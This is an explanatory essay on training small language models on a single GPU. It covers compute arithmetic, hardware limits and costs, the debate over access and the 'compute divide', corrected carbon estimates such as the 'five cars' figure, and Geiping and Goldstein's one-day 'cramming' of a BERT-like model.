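# Training small language models on a single GPU: energy, carbon and access to NLP research

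## How a language model is trained and what the training costs

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Translation tools, search engines and chatbots all run on such models, and natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, now does most of its work with them. The largest models take enormous amounts of computing to train. Google trained PaLM, a 2022 model, on 6,144 specialised processors for 50 days (Geiping and Goldstein, 2022, *Cramming*). A small language model (here, one with roughly 10 million to 3 billion adjustable numbers) needs far less, and a researcher can train one from scratch on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that renders images in a gaming computer. People disagree about whether such runs make NLP cleaner and open it to more researchers. Much of that disagreement is about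 computing, electricity and money, and how much of each a run uses depends on how training works.

### Parameters, tokens and the training step

A language model's adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and are stored in large tables. A separate tool first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of some tens of thousands of entries. The model then makes a prediction by multiplying its input by one table after another. Almost all current language models arrange these tables in a stack of similar layers, a design known as the Transformer.

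Training starts with random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the model receives a batch of text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position it has to predict. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over all predictions. The loss is high when the model gave the correct tokens low probabilities. A second calculation runs backwards through the layers and finds whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

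*L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) documents one such run from start to finish. The model has 134,515,008 parameters in 30 layers, and it trained on one NVIDIA L20, a data-centre card. Each step covered 528,384 tokens of educational web text, and after 18,928 steps the model had processed 10 billion tokens. Its loss on text outside the training set was then 2.87, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 18 tokens at each position. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of about 10.8.

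Losses are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way. *MiniGPT* (2026) describes a teaching-sized model of 10.77 million parameters that reached a loss of 1.48 on Shakespeare's plays. Its tokens are single characters, so it had far fewer options to choose between at each prediction. It is a much weaker model than Li's, though its output had speaker names, line breaks and something like dialogue.

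### Encoders and decoders

Two kinds of Transformer matter for single-GPU work. An encoder such as BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, learns to use the words on both sides to predict tokens that the training program has hidden in a passage. A decoder, such as a model in OpenAI's GPT series, learns to predict the next token from only the preceding ones.

A decoder can therefore write text by adding its prediction to the end of the text and repeating the process with the longer text. An encoder has no natural way to produce a long passage, but it uses context on both sides, which suits tasks such as sorting reviews into good and bad or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers usually test an encoder after some further training on each task. They often test a decoder without any, by checking which of several continuations it assigns the highest probability,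 so the two kinds of model's scores seldom measure the same thing.

### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and an exaFLOP is 10^18 of them. When a token passes forward through the model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward calculation needs two more rounds of the same size. One finds the correction for the layer's weights, and the other finds the correction to hand down to the layer below. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of a 2025 online textbook from Google DeepMind, derives the total in this way as 2 forward and 4 backward:

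training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Every token has to pass through every weight, so doubling the number of parameters or tokens doubles the computation. At 6 floating-point operations per parameter per token, training a model with 135 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 135,000,000 × 10,000,000,000 operations, or about 8 exaFLOP.

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and is still the standard shorthand. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) teach it at the University of Washington, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on model scaling, uses the same factor of 6.

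The estimate of 8 exaFLOP leaves out attention, the operation in which the model compares each token with the others in the passage. The computation this takes grows with the passage's length. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignores attention because it typically makes up less than 10% of the total. The omission is larger for small models. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the extra computation at T/(8D) of the original estimate, where T is the passage length in tokens and D is the model's width, or how many numbers represent each token. Li's model is 576 wide and was trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, so attention adds 44%, which brings the total closer to 12 exaFLOP.

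The shorthand still works for comparing runs, as long as they are all counted the same way. Some published figures are based on a different count. Geiping and Goldstein's 680 exaFLOP for the original BERT, for example, is the most the hardware could have done in the training time, and real runs never reach that maximum.

### What a GPU does, and where it runs out

Multiplying large tables requires many multiplications and additions, and a GPU performs many of them at once. *All About Rooflines*, in How To Scale Your Model, gives three limits on any such chip: how fast it calculates, how fast it moves data from its memory, and how much the memory holds.

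A GPU's calculating speed determines how many tokens it can process per day. Li's card averaged 38,541 tokens a second, or about 3.3 billion a day, so the 10 billion tokens took 72 hours. SmolLM-135M, a public model of the same size, trained on 600 billion tokens, which would take six months at Li's rate. Predicting such times from a specification sheet is risky. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre card, has a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and at that speed it would finish 8 exaFLOP in a little over two hours. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) compared estimates of this type with measured speeds in *$100K or 100 Days* and found them too optimistic by a factor of six for training code without special tuning.

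Some of the shortfall comes from moving data. An H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. A weight stored in two bytes needs two operations per token, so the chip is fully used only if it applies each weight to about 300 tokens per fetch. Training easily reaches that number because it processes text in large batches, but generating text one token at a time often doesn't.

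A GPU's memory limits the size of the model it can train. Running a model at 16-bit precision takes about 2 bytes per parameter, plus up to 20% overhead, according to *Transformer Math*, a 2023 guide from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the card must also hold the corrections (2 bytes) and the optimizer's records (12 bytes), which include a more precise copy of every weight. A model of 1 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 GB and one of 3 billion needs about 48 GB, plus space for intermediate results.

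For very small models, those intermediate results take up most of the memory. By the 16-byte rule, Li's model needs a little over 2 GB, but the fastest configuration in Li's tests, with 16 passages on the card at a time, peaked at 25 GB. To use less of the card's memory, the program can split a batch into smaller lots and add up their corrections before changing the weights, discard intermediate results and recompute them later, or move data to the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower. Most of these methods increase training time.

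Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long the original training recipes of Pythia, a family of open decoder models, would take on each of four GPUs. They searched for the fastest settings on each GPU, timed a few training steps, and extrapolated to the full run.

| Card | Class | Memory | Days to train Pythia-160M | Days to train Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | Consumer | 24 GB | 41 | 370 |
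| A6000 | Workstation | 48 GB | 29 | 152 |
| A100 | Data centre | 80 GB | 14 | 72 |
| H100 | Data centre | 80 GB | 7 | 34 |

The consumer card takes about three times as long as the A100 to train a model with 160 million parameters and five times as long for one with 1 billion. None of the four GPUs could train the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia on its own. This agrees with the rule of thumb, by which the model needs about 110 GB of memory.

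Newer cards have changed these limits, but the classes still differ in much the same ways. Consumer cards go into ordinary desktop computers. NVIDIA's specifications for the *GeForce RTX 5090* list 32 GB of memory, a power draw of 575 watts and no NVLink, the company's fast connection between cards, so several of them work together less well. Workstation cards also fit in a desktop machine but have more memory, which on some models detects and corrects its own errors. This is useful in runs that last for weeks. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB and draws up to 600 watts, according to NVIDIA. Data-centre cards go into servers, where fast links connect them. SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H100* lists 180 GB and 1,000 watts for the B200, against 80 GB and 700 watts for the H100. The newest type, Rubin, has 288 GB, and NVIDIA sells it in racks of 72.

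The classes of GPU used to differ clearly in price. In 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues found an RTX 3090 for $1,300, an A6000 for $4,800 and an A100 for $19,000. Consumer cards have since become much more expensive. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026). By mid-September 2026 US buyers could find it online only from third-party sellers, most of whom wanted $6,500 to $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*.

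### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and the amount of computing used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, provided there is enough data. Using ten times as much computing lowers it by about 11%, if the model's size grows to match, and each further reduction of 11% requires another tenfold increase. Geiping and Goldstein found that the same pattern holds for an encoder trained for one day on one GPU.

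Scaling laws also help researchers divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) defines the problem as finding the model size that gives the lowest loss for a given number of FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues favoured very large models and relatively little data, but later work at DeepMind led to a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 135 million parameters, that would mean 2.7 billion tokens.

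Makers of small models train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Li's model was trained on about 97 tokens per parameter by the end of its pretraining, and SmolLM-135M on more than 4,000. The 20-token rule minimises only the compute used for training, and training a small model for longer doesn't increase the compute needed to run it. EleutherAI advises against training any large language model on fewer than 200 billion tokens, because the results are usually poor even when the ratio is optimal. Training a model of 135 million parameters on that many tokens would take two months on a card like Li's.

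### Pretraining, fine-tuning and use

All the figures so far are for pretraining, which takes a model from random weights to a general command of language. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, specific dataset, such as examples of instructions and good answers. The 6-FLOP rule also applies to fine-tuning, but the number of tokens is usually far lower. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes a thousandth of the computation needed to pretrain the same model on 10 billion.

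Some kinds of training need a different calculation. Fine-tuning sometimes adjusts only a small share of the weights. In such cases, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions of published models, lowers the parameter count but still allows for the computation that the frozen weights require. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and the training program rewards the good ones. Generating those answers takes extra computation, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts it separately.

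Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Pretraining on 10 billion tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as processing 30 billion tokens with the trained model. The electricity use may differ, because a GPU generating text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for memory.

### From computing to electricity and carbon

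Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts, and Li's card drew about 350. Energy is power multiplied by time, usually measured in kilowatt-hours, so the card alone used about 25 kilowatt-hours in 72 hours. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use, so a PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overheads add 20%. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour, in kilograms of CO2 equivalent, and it depends on how the local grid generates its power.

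## What supporters and sceptics of single-GPU training claim

Supporters and sceptics of single-GPU training agree that a run like Li's is cheap, but disagree about what follows from that. The supporters' claims about access and emissions draw on two papers. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the electricity, money and carbon that went into several language models. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) proposed that researchers judge a new method by its efficiency as well as its accuracy. Both papers expressed concern about emissions and about who could still afford to do research.

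### The argument from access

Strubell and colleagues wrote that ten years earlier most NLP researchers could develop their models on a laptop or an ordinary server, while many newer models needed several GPUs or other specialised chips. They argued that researchers without such machines would have to drop good ideas, that funding would go to groups that already had it, and that poorer groups would end up renting from commercial cloud companies. They proposed a government-funded computing centre for academics, and calculated that buying the hardware for one of their own projects would have cost about $145,000, roughly half the price of renting it on demand.

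Geiping and Goldstein proposed to shrink the training instead. They note that few researchers feel able to train a language model, yet many questions about these models require training one, such as which pretraining task works best, which training text lies behind a given prediction, and whether an attacker can find out what the training data contained or corrupt a model by planting text in it. If a small run is a workable stand-in for a large one, a researcher with one GPU can study all of these. They add that where it is unclear whether the law permits models trained on public text of uncertain origin, a practitioner could train a new one on a source they trust.

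Geiping and Goldstein's case for studying language models through small training runs depends on the findings carrying over to large models, which they state as a condition. Their encoder, trained in one day, came close to BERT on standard language tests. This is evidence that small runs can produce useful models, but it doesn't show whether a finding about text planted in the training data of a small model would also hold for a large one.

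Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Puro-2B* that researchers need to run the training themselves. They sort models into three levels of openness. Closed models such as GPT are available only as a service. Open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama come with their trained parameters, but generally not the exact training data or the order in which it was used. Open-recipe models also come with the data, code and settings, so others can in principle repeat the training.

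Luo and colleagues estimate that, at rental rates, repeating the training of the open-recipe model SmolLM3-3B would cost $719,000, and even the cheaper OLMoE would cost $200,000. They describe such models as "open to the world but out of reach" for what they call poor labs. Their own recipe produced a model of 2 billion parameters for less than $7,000 in computing. It also let them make a controlled comparison, in which they continued training the same half-trained model with two different orderings of the data and followed the difference through later fine-tuning. Researchers who have only a model's finished weights cannot make this comparison.

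Puro-2B, however, was trained on 24 RTX 5090 cards and later 96, rather than on a single GPU, and an investment firm donated some of the computing. The project supports the argument that affordable pretraining is worth having, but it also shows that a "poor lab" may need many more than one card to train a model of that size.

Other supporters have gone to the opposite extreme and studied very small models. In *Tiny language models* (2025), Gross, Tzach and colleagues, physicists and brain researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, start from the claim that only a few dominant companies can now pretrain large models, and ask whether very small ones behave in qualitatively the same way. They pretrained a six-layer encoder on samples of Wikipedia, fine-tuned it to sort sentences into categories, and compared it with the same encoder without pretraining. Pretraining on a random sample of 90,000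 paragraphs, about 1.5% of the full set, gave about three quarters of the largest accuracy gain they saw. The well-known benefit of pretraining for later tasks therefore does appear at a tiny scale, but the experiment covers only that effect, on fairly simple classification tasks.

### The compute divide

Sceptics of the access argument point out that cheaper small training runs do not narrow the gap between a lone researcher and the leading laboratories. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called this gap the "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI*. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to study how the rise of deep learning had changed who published there.

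In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image recognition contest, and researchers suddenly wanted GPUs, which few had expected to need. Fields such as software engineering were much less affected, so Ahmed and Wahed used publication patterns in those fields to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without this unexpected demand. The largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than the estimate, and universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked from 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those from 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

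Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of this change to computing power. Before 2012, they argue, researchers used much the same machines and competed mainly on ideas, whereas specialised hardware now gives some groups an advantage. The evidence for this explanation is less direct than the evidence for the change itself. It comes from a text analysis of the papers, which found that large firms publish more on deep learning than either elite or other universities do. Large firms also have private data and can pay for scarce staff. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. If data and staff explain much of the divergence, cheaper training would reverse even less of it.

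*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) uses a database of 650 notable models. Among models in the top quarter for computing used, compared with others of the same period, the share produced by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industry laboratories alone made 16 and academic institutions alone made one. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams.

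Sceptics point out that the computing used to train notable models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, so a method that cuts the computing needed for a small run tenfold equals about 20 months of growth at the frontier. Large laboratories can also adopt most such methods, and when they do, the gap between them and outsiders stays the same. Sceptics therefore expect outsiders to continue to play a small part in developing and checking the most capable models, whatever one GPU can do. Besiroglu and colleagues are most concerned about the checking, because they expect influential models to receive less independent scrutiny.

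Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that industry made nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. They add that researchers also need time, technical staff and people to handle grant applications, and that universities differ greatly in how much of these they can offer, so cheap hardware may not help much.

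Supporters of single-GPU training can accept all these figures, which are a strong objection only to a promise of parity with the largest laboratory. A researcher who wants to compare two pretraining tasks does not need to match it. Besiroglu and colleagues also measure a model's size relative to others of its time, so the academic share can fall even while the models academics can train improve every year.

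The two sides also interpret academics' choice of smaller-scale research differently. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics were moving towards research that needs less computing and towards open models from industry. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. They see this as a consequence of the divide, because the companies that release models also influence what everyone else studies. Geiping and Goldstein see small-scale training as a chance to work on questions that researchers cannot currently pursue on large models. Both could be right, since a researcher who trains a small encoder from scratch at least chooses the data and the method.

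### Four meanings of "democratise"

Arguments about access often depend on the word "democratise", which people use in different senses. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four in *Democratising AI*. Democratising use means making AI tools easier for many people to run. Democratising development means helping more people design and build them. Democratising profits means spreading the money AI earns. Democratising governance means giving the people AI affects a say in decisions about it, for instance through citizens' assemblies or existing legislatures.

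These aims can conflict. A public with a real say might choose to restrict access to some systems, and governments could limit computing power to stop dangerous ones. Seger and colleagues therefore suggest that people who only mean "available to everyone" use a plainer term such as "broad accessibility".

NLP researchers usually use "democratisation" to mean access. In *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) read every relevant use of "democracy" and related words in 506 papers from four leading publication venues. Of the 213 papers whose theme was democratisation, 59% did not explain what would bring it about and 75% named no goal. Among papers that did name a cause, reduced computing was one of the most common. One excerpt contains the phrase "democratizing the cost of pretraining" without specifying for whom or to what end.

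Seger and colleagues describe four meanings of AI democratisation. A fifth, being able to do research that other researchers take seriously, matters as much in the dispute over single-GPU training. Schwartz and colleagues had this in mind when they hoped that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could write papers good enough for the leading conferences. Building a model does not guarantee that a researcher can publish influential work about it.

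For supporters of single-GPU training, access means being able to build models. Geiping and Goldstein want a researcher of modest means to be able to train a model, and Luo and colleagues want small laboratories to be able to repeat and alter a whole training recipe. Deakin University's *The environmental cost of genAI* (2026) makes a more popular case for small models, in which access means being able to use them. A firm can run a small model on equipment it already owns, whether a lone researcher or a large company trained it.

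Ahmed and Wahed define democratising AI in the building sense, as making it possible for everyone to create AI systems. But they measure papers at prestigious conferences, so their evidence is about participation in prestigious research. Besiroglu and colleagues are concerned with such participation too and, because they worry about scrutiny, with control over powerful systems. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, go furthest by arguing that democratising AI effectively requires democratic governance. A cheap training run contributes almost nothing to democratic governance.

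Separating the meanings of "access" resolves some of the conflict. Training on one GPU can let more people build models even as the leading companies' influence over AI grows. The main remaining disagreement is about whether someone who has built a small model can make the result matter.

Even people who want to build models need more than a cheap training run. Seger and colleagues list training courses, data, internet connections and project coordination among the ways to help more people take part in development. Their example is BLOOM, an open model that works in 46 languages. More than 1,000 volunteers built it over a year. The French government provided money, and the company Hugging Face coordinated the work.

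### The argument from emissions

Schwartz and colleagues began their environmental case by citing an estimate that the computing used to train the leading deep-learning models rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They called research that gets better results through massive computing "Red AI". Each further improvement takes more computing because of the diminishing returns that scaling laws describe. "Green AI" is research that produces new results without using more computing, and ideally while using less. Later writers have mostly kept that definition, according to a 2025 review titled *Green AI*.

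Schwartz and colleagues link emissions to the field's incentives, arguing that researchers pursue accuracy because conferences and public rankings reward it. To check this, they sampled 60 papers from leading conferences. At ACL, the main NLP conference, 90% of the sampled papers mainly aimed to improve accuracy and 10% offered a new result on efficiency. They concluded that researchers would have a reason to use less computation if reviewers also gave credit for efficiency. They considered computationally intensive research valuable and did not want to stop it, but they wanted research that uses less computation to be respected too.

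They recommended reporting the FLOP count to compare methods fairly, because the number of operations is the same everywhere, while carbon depends on the local power supply and running time depends on the machine and its other workloads. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, a Google-led group (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) later objected that the FLOP count is a poor guide to energy, since fetching a number from a chip's main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as one operation at 16-bit precision. A model that does more arithmetic but fetches less data can therefore use less energy. The FLOP count is still useful for comparing similar models on similar hardware, but a claim about carbon requires measuring electricity use.

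Single-GPU training fits the Green AI programme well. When the rules limit training to one GPU for one day, the computing budget becomes part of the result, and researchers can improve their score only by using that budget better. However, a small run reduces emissions only if it replaces a larger one.

### Where the "five cars" came from

The best-known number in this debate, from Strubell and colleagues, is an estimate for a neural architecture search, in which a program automatically tries many model designs and keeps the best. A Google team had used such a search to find the Evolved Transformer, an improved design for translation and other language tasks. Many readers have mistaken the number for an estimate of training one model.

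The Google team had reported 979 million training steps for the whole search but not the electricity used, so Strubell and colleagues calculated it. The large version of the original Transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. At that pace, the search would take 274,120 hours, as long as 3,263 complete training runs. The eight cards and the computer around them drew about 1.5 kilowatts, which came to a total of 656,347 kilowatt-hours at the data-centre average PUE of 1.58. Using the average carbon intensity of US electricity, they converted this to 626,155 pounds of CO2 equivalent, or 284 tonnes. That is about five times the 57 tonnes their table gave for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel.

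The table listed emissions of 192 pounds (87 kilograms) for a single ordinary training run of the large Transformer, one line above the figure for the search. Journalists and some researchers nevertheless applied the five-car comparison to the training of one model.

The estimate for the search was far too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, had access to Google's records and found two causes. First, the estimate was based on training full-size models during the search, which made it 18.7 times too high. To save time and money, Google had tested designs on a small substitute task and enlarged only the winners. Second, Google had used its own chips, which are more efficient at this work than P100s, in a data centre with less overhead than average. This accounted for another factor of about five. The search actually used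 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate.

| Activity | Strubell and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One training run of the large Transformer, on P100 GPUs in an average US data centre | 87 kg | 136 kg |
| Architecture search for the Evolved Transformer | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |
| One training run of the Evolved Transformer, on Google chips in Iowa | not estimated | 14 kg |

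The mistake was limited to the estimate for the search. In the table, Google's figure for one ordinary training run on the same type of GPU is higher than the 2019 estimate.

The corrected numbers also depend on the accounting method. In 2022 Patterson and colleagues wrote that training the Evolved Transformer emits only 2.4 kilograms, about 120,000 times less than some papers had claimed. That figure counts the clean electricity Google bought for the data centre. Without those purchases, the run emitted 14 kilograms and the error was a factor of about 20,000, which is still enormous. A carbon figure therefore means little unless its author explains how the electricity was counted.

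Patterson and colleagues called the original estimate understandable, since outsiders had no access to Google's internal information, and Strubell commented on their first paper before publication. But the misreading has persisted. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025), Zschache and Hartwig of the German Environment Agency still wrote that training a single large model can emit as much carbon as five cars. They also wrote, incorrectly, that the figure includes thousands of tuning jobs. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, including Strubell, blame such myths on missing data. When companies publish little, people rely on rough estimates, which lose their caveats as they spread.

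Much of the 2019 argument still holds. Strubell and colleagues also went through the complete logs of one of their own projects, a model that analyses the grammar of sentences. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours and cost at most $175 in rented computing. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, equal to 27 years on one GPU, and would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000 to rent. These numbers came from records, so the correction does not affect them. They support the view that trial runs can cost far more than the final run.

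The claim about large models has also become true since 2019. Patterson and colleagues estimated that the single training run behind GPT-3, in 2020, used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken estimate of 284 tonnes and almost ten times the car's lifetime emissions. The case for equal access to computers never depended on the carbon estimate.

### The sceptical case on emissions

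Environmental sceptics argue that a small final training run is the wrong place to look for emissions cuts, because most emissions occur elsewhere. Most of their evidence comes from Patterson and colleagues, who nevertheless agree with much of what Strubell's and Schwartz's groups asked for.

Running trained models can take more energy than training them. According to Google's records for a week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021, it took more than half of the electricity the company used for machine learning. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues cited estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that it accounts for 80 to 90% of machine-learning computing demand. If 90% of a model's energy goes into use, a training run that takes twice as much energy can still reduce the total, provided that it cuts the energy needed to run the model by 20%. The extra computing for the Evolved Transformer search also reduced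 emissions overall. Google used the design in one later model, Meena, and saved about 48 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 15 times what the search had emitted.

Patterson and colleagues accept that, as Strubell's logs show, counting only the final run leaves out the failed attempts and trials before it. In their 2022 paper they also suggest that making computing equipment of all kinds is probably a bigger climate problem than the electricity that machine learning uses. A researcher who buys a new card for small runs adds to these manufacturing emissions.

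They also found that the carbon intensity of electricity differs by a factof five to ten between data centres, even within one country. A desktop computer runs on whatever the local grid supplies, so a small, efficient run can lose much of its advantage where that electricity is carbon-intensive.

Patterson and colleagues disagree with the sceptics' last premise, that total computing keeps rising regardless of how much a single run uses. They found that machine learning consistently accounted for 10 to 15% of Google's electricity use over those three years, even as the company did more machine learning. They predicted that the carbon footprint of training would level off during the 2020s and then shrink if everyone adopted efficient models, chips and data centres.

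Their own numbers give some reason for doubt. Google's electricity use rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so even a steady share of it was a growing amount. The measurements also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and the rush to build data centres that followed. Allen and Taufer report that the computing used for notable models has continued to double about every five months. Electricity use does not rise in proportion, because chips improve, so this does not settle the question. But the forecast assumed good practice throughout the field, and it is weak evidence that total electricity use is under control.

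Together, the sceptics' premises show that the direct saving from a small run is limited, not that small runs are wasteful. On those premises, any larger benefit has to come from changing what other people do, which is what Schwartz and colleagues had hoped for when they asked reviewers to reward efficiency.

### Where they part

Supporters and sceptics agree on much. Patterson and colleagues endorse efficiency as a criterion for publishing research on expensive models, and write that cheaper training lets more people participate. Geiping and Goldstein concede that scaling laws make scaling down hard. The remaining disagreements concern six questions.

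- What can one GPU produce? Geiping and Goldstein's hopes for research depend on small runs that behave like large ones. Luo and colleagues needed dozens of cards for a model of 2 billion parameters.
- How much energy does a small run save? The answer depends on which larger run it replaces, if any, as well as on the hardware and the local grid.
- What does the final run leave out? Strubell's logs and Google's records both suggest that trials and everyday use matter more, but a researcher who trains one small model for an experiment may never put it into use at all.
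- Who can take part? A lower price helps people who already have the skills, the data and a suitable card. Allen and Taufer doubt that money for hardware is the main obstacle at many universities.
- Does small-scale work count? If reviewers and large laboratories ignore findings from small models, access to training would not give a researcher much influence.
- Is pretraining the right route? Strubell and colleagues wanted shared academic computers, and Besiroglu and colleagues recommend national computing centres and wider sharing of pretrained models. Fine-tuning is the cheap alternative, but it leaves the original choice of data and method with whoever trained it.

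## Training a BERT-like model in one day on one GPU

In December 2022 Geiping and Goldstein, of the University of Maryland, tested how good a language model one researcher could train from scratch on one GPU in one day. They called this "cramming", as in studying the day before a test, and compared the result with BERT, the encoder Google released in 2018. A revised paper with better scores appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2023. Other researchers have since applied the same one-day limit to speech and protein models.

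### BERT, RoBERTa and the GLUE tests

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a BERT model with 110 million parameters on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion words from the English Wikipedia. The model learned to predict 15% of the tokens in each passage, most of which were hidden, and to judge whether one stretch of text followed another. Anyone with a GPU could then fine-tune it for a particular task in a few hours.

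Pretraining took far more computing. BERT took four days on 16 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found in *RoBERTa* that BERT was still "significantly undertrained". They kept its design, dropped the second pretraining exercise, and trained for longer on ten times as much text (160 GB instead of 16). Their model, also called RoBERTa, equalled or beat every model released since BERT.

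Researchers compared these models on GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of nine datasets that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed to favour models whose knowledge carries over between tasks. Each question concerns one sentence or a pair, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, or whether the second sentence follows from the first. The model answers with a label or, in one dataset, a rating of how similar two sentences are. Like Devlin and colleagues, Geiping and Goldstein left out one dataset with known problems and averaged the scores on the other eight.

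A network with BERT's architecture, fine-tuned from random weights, still averages 45.5 because guessing often works when a question has only two or three possible answers. The fully trained BERT averages about 81. Pretraining therefore adds about 35 points, and a two-point gap near the top is small by comparison.

### One day on eight cards

Izsak, Berchansky and Levy (2021), in *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget*, had already cut the training time for a BERT-like model to 24 hours. They used one server with eight Titan V cards, each with 12 GB of memory, and estimated that a run would cost $50 to $100 at cloud prices. On the same machine, Google's original code would have needed almost six days for the standard BERT and nearly four weeks for a larger version with 340 million parameters. They trained the larger version because larger models tend to do better when training time is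 fixed.

Part of the saving came from efficient software and from cutting passages to 128 tokens, a quarter of BERT's maximum. Izsak and colleagues also made an important change to the learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. BERT's recipe raises the rate over the first 10,000 steps and then lowers it to zero over the rest of a million. A run that stops after a day ends while the rate is still high, before the small final adjustments that bring the loss down, so they fit the whole schedule into the day. After 24 hours, their best settings reached a loss of 1.72, while BERT's own settings gave 2.05 for the standard model and 2.32 for the larger one.

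The finished model averaged 81.1 on GLUE's test questions, compared with 81.5 for BERT. The same recipe, with no new tuning, produced a French model that scored 78.5% on a test of inference, compared with 79.1% for an established French model. The price per run excludes the search for good settings, which covered 108 combinations and abandoned the weaker ones after 3 or 12 hours. Izsak and colleagues hoped to "democratize the art of pretraining", but their recipe called for a server with eight GPUs.

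### The rules of cramming

Geiping and Goldstein allowed themselves much less. Their rules were as follows.

- Training lasts 24 hours on one GPU.
- The model is a Transformer of any size, which starts from random weights and learns by predicting hidden tokens.
- No pretrained model may play any part, even in choosing the training text.
- Any raw text is allowed. Downloading it, cleaning it and cutting it into tokens do not count towards the 24 hours.
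- The test is GLUE, after at most five passes over each task's training questions and with the same settings for every task. Fine-tuning time does not count either.

The ban on pretrained models stops researchers from training a small model to copy a large one. That method works well, but the compute used to train the large model would go uncounted. The limits on fine-tuning keep a weak model from gaining points through elaborate adjustment to each test.

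The exemption for data preparation is generous because some of the work takes a lot of RAM, even though none of it needs a GPU. Geiping and Goldstein later published preprocessed text that others could stream rather than prepare their own.

The experiment was run separately on three cards. The RTX 2080 Ti is a gaming card released in September 2018, just before BERT, while the A4000 and A6000 are newer workstation cards. The paper's abstract describes the hardware as a "single consumer GPU", but the best scores come from the A6000.

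| Run | Hardware | Time | Peak budget (exaFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1,024 V100 GPUs | 1.25 days | 13,824 |
| BERT | 16 TPUs | 4 days | 680 |
| Izsak and colleagues | 8 GPUs | 1 day | 86 |
| Cramming | 1 A6000 | 1 day | 13 |
| Cramming | 1 A4000 | 1 day | 8 |
| Cramming | 1 RTX 2080 Ti | 1 day | 5 |

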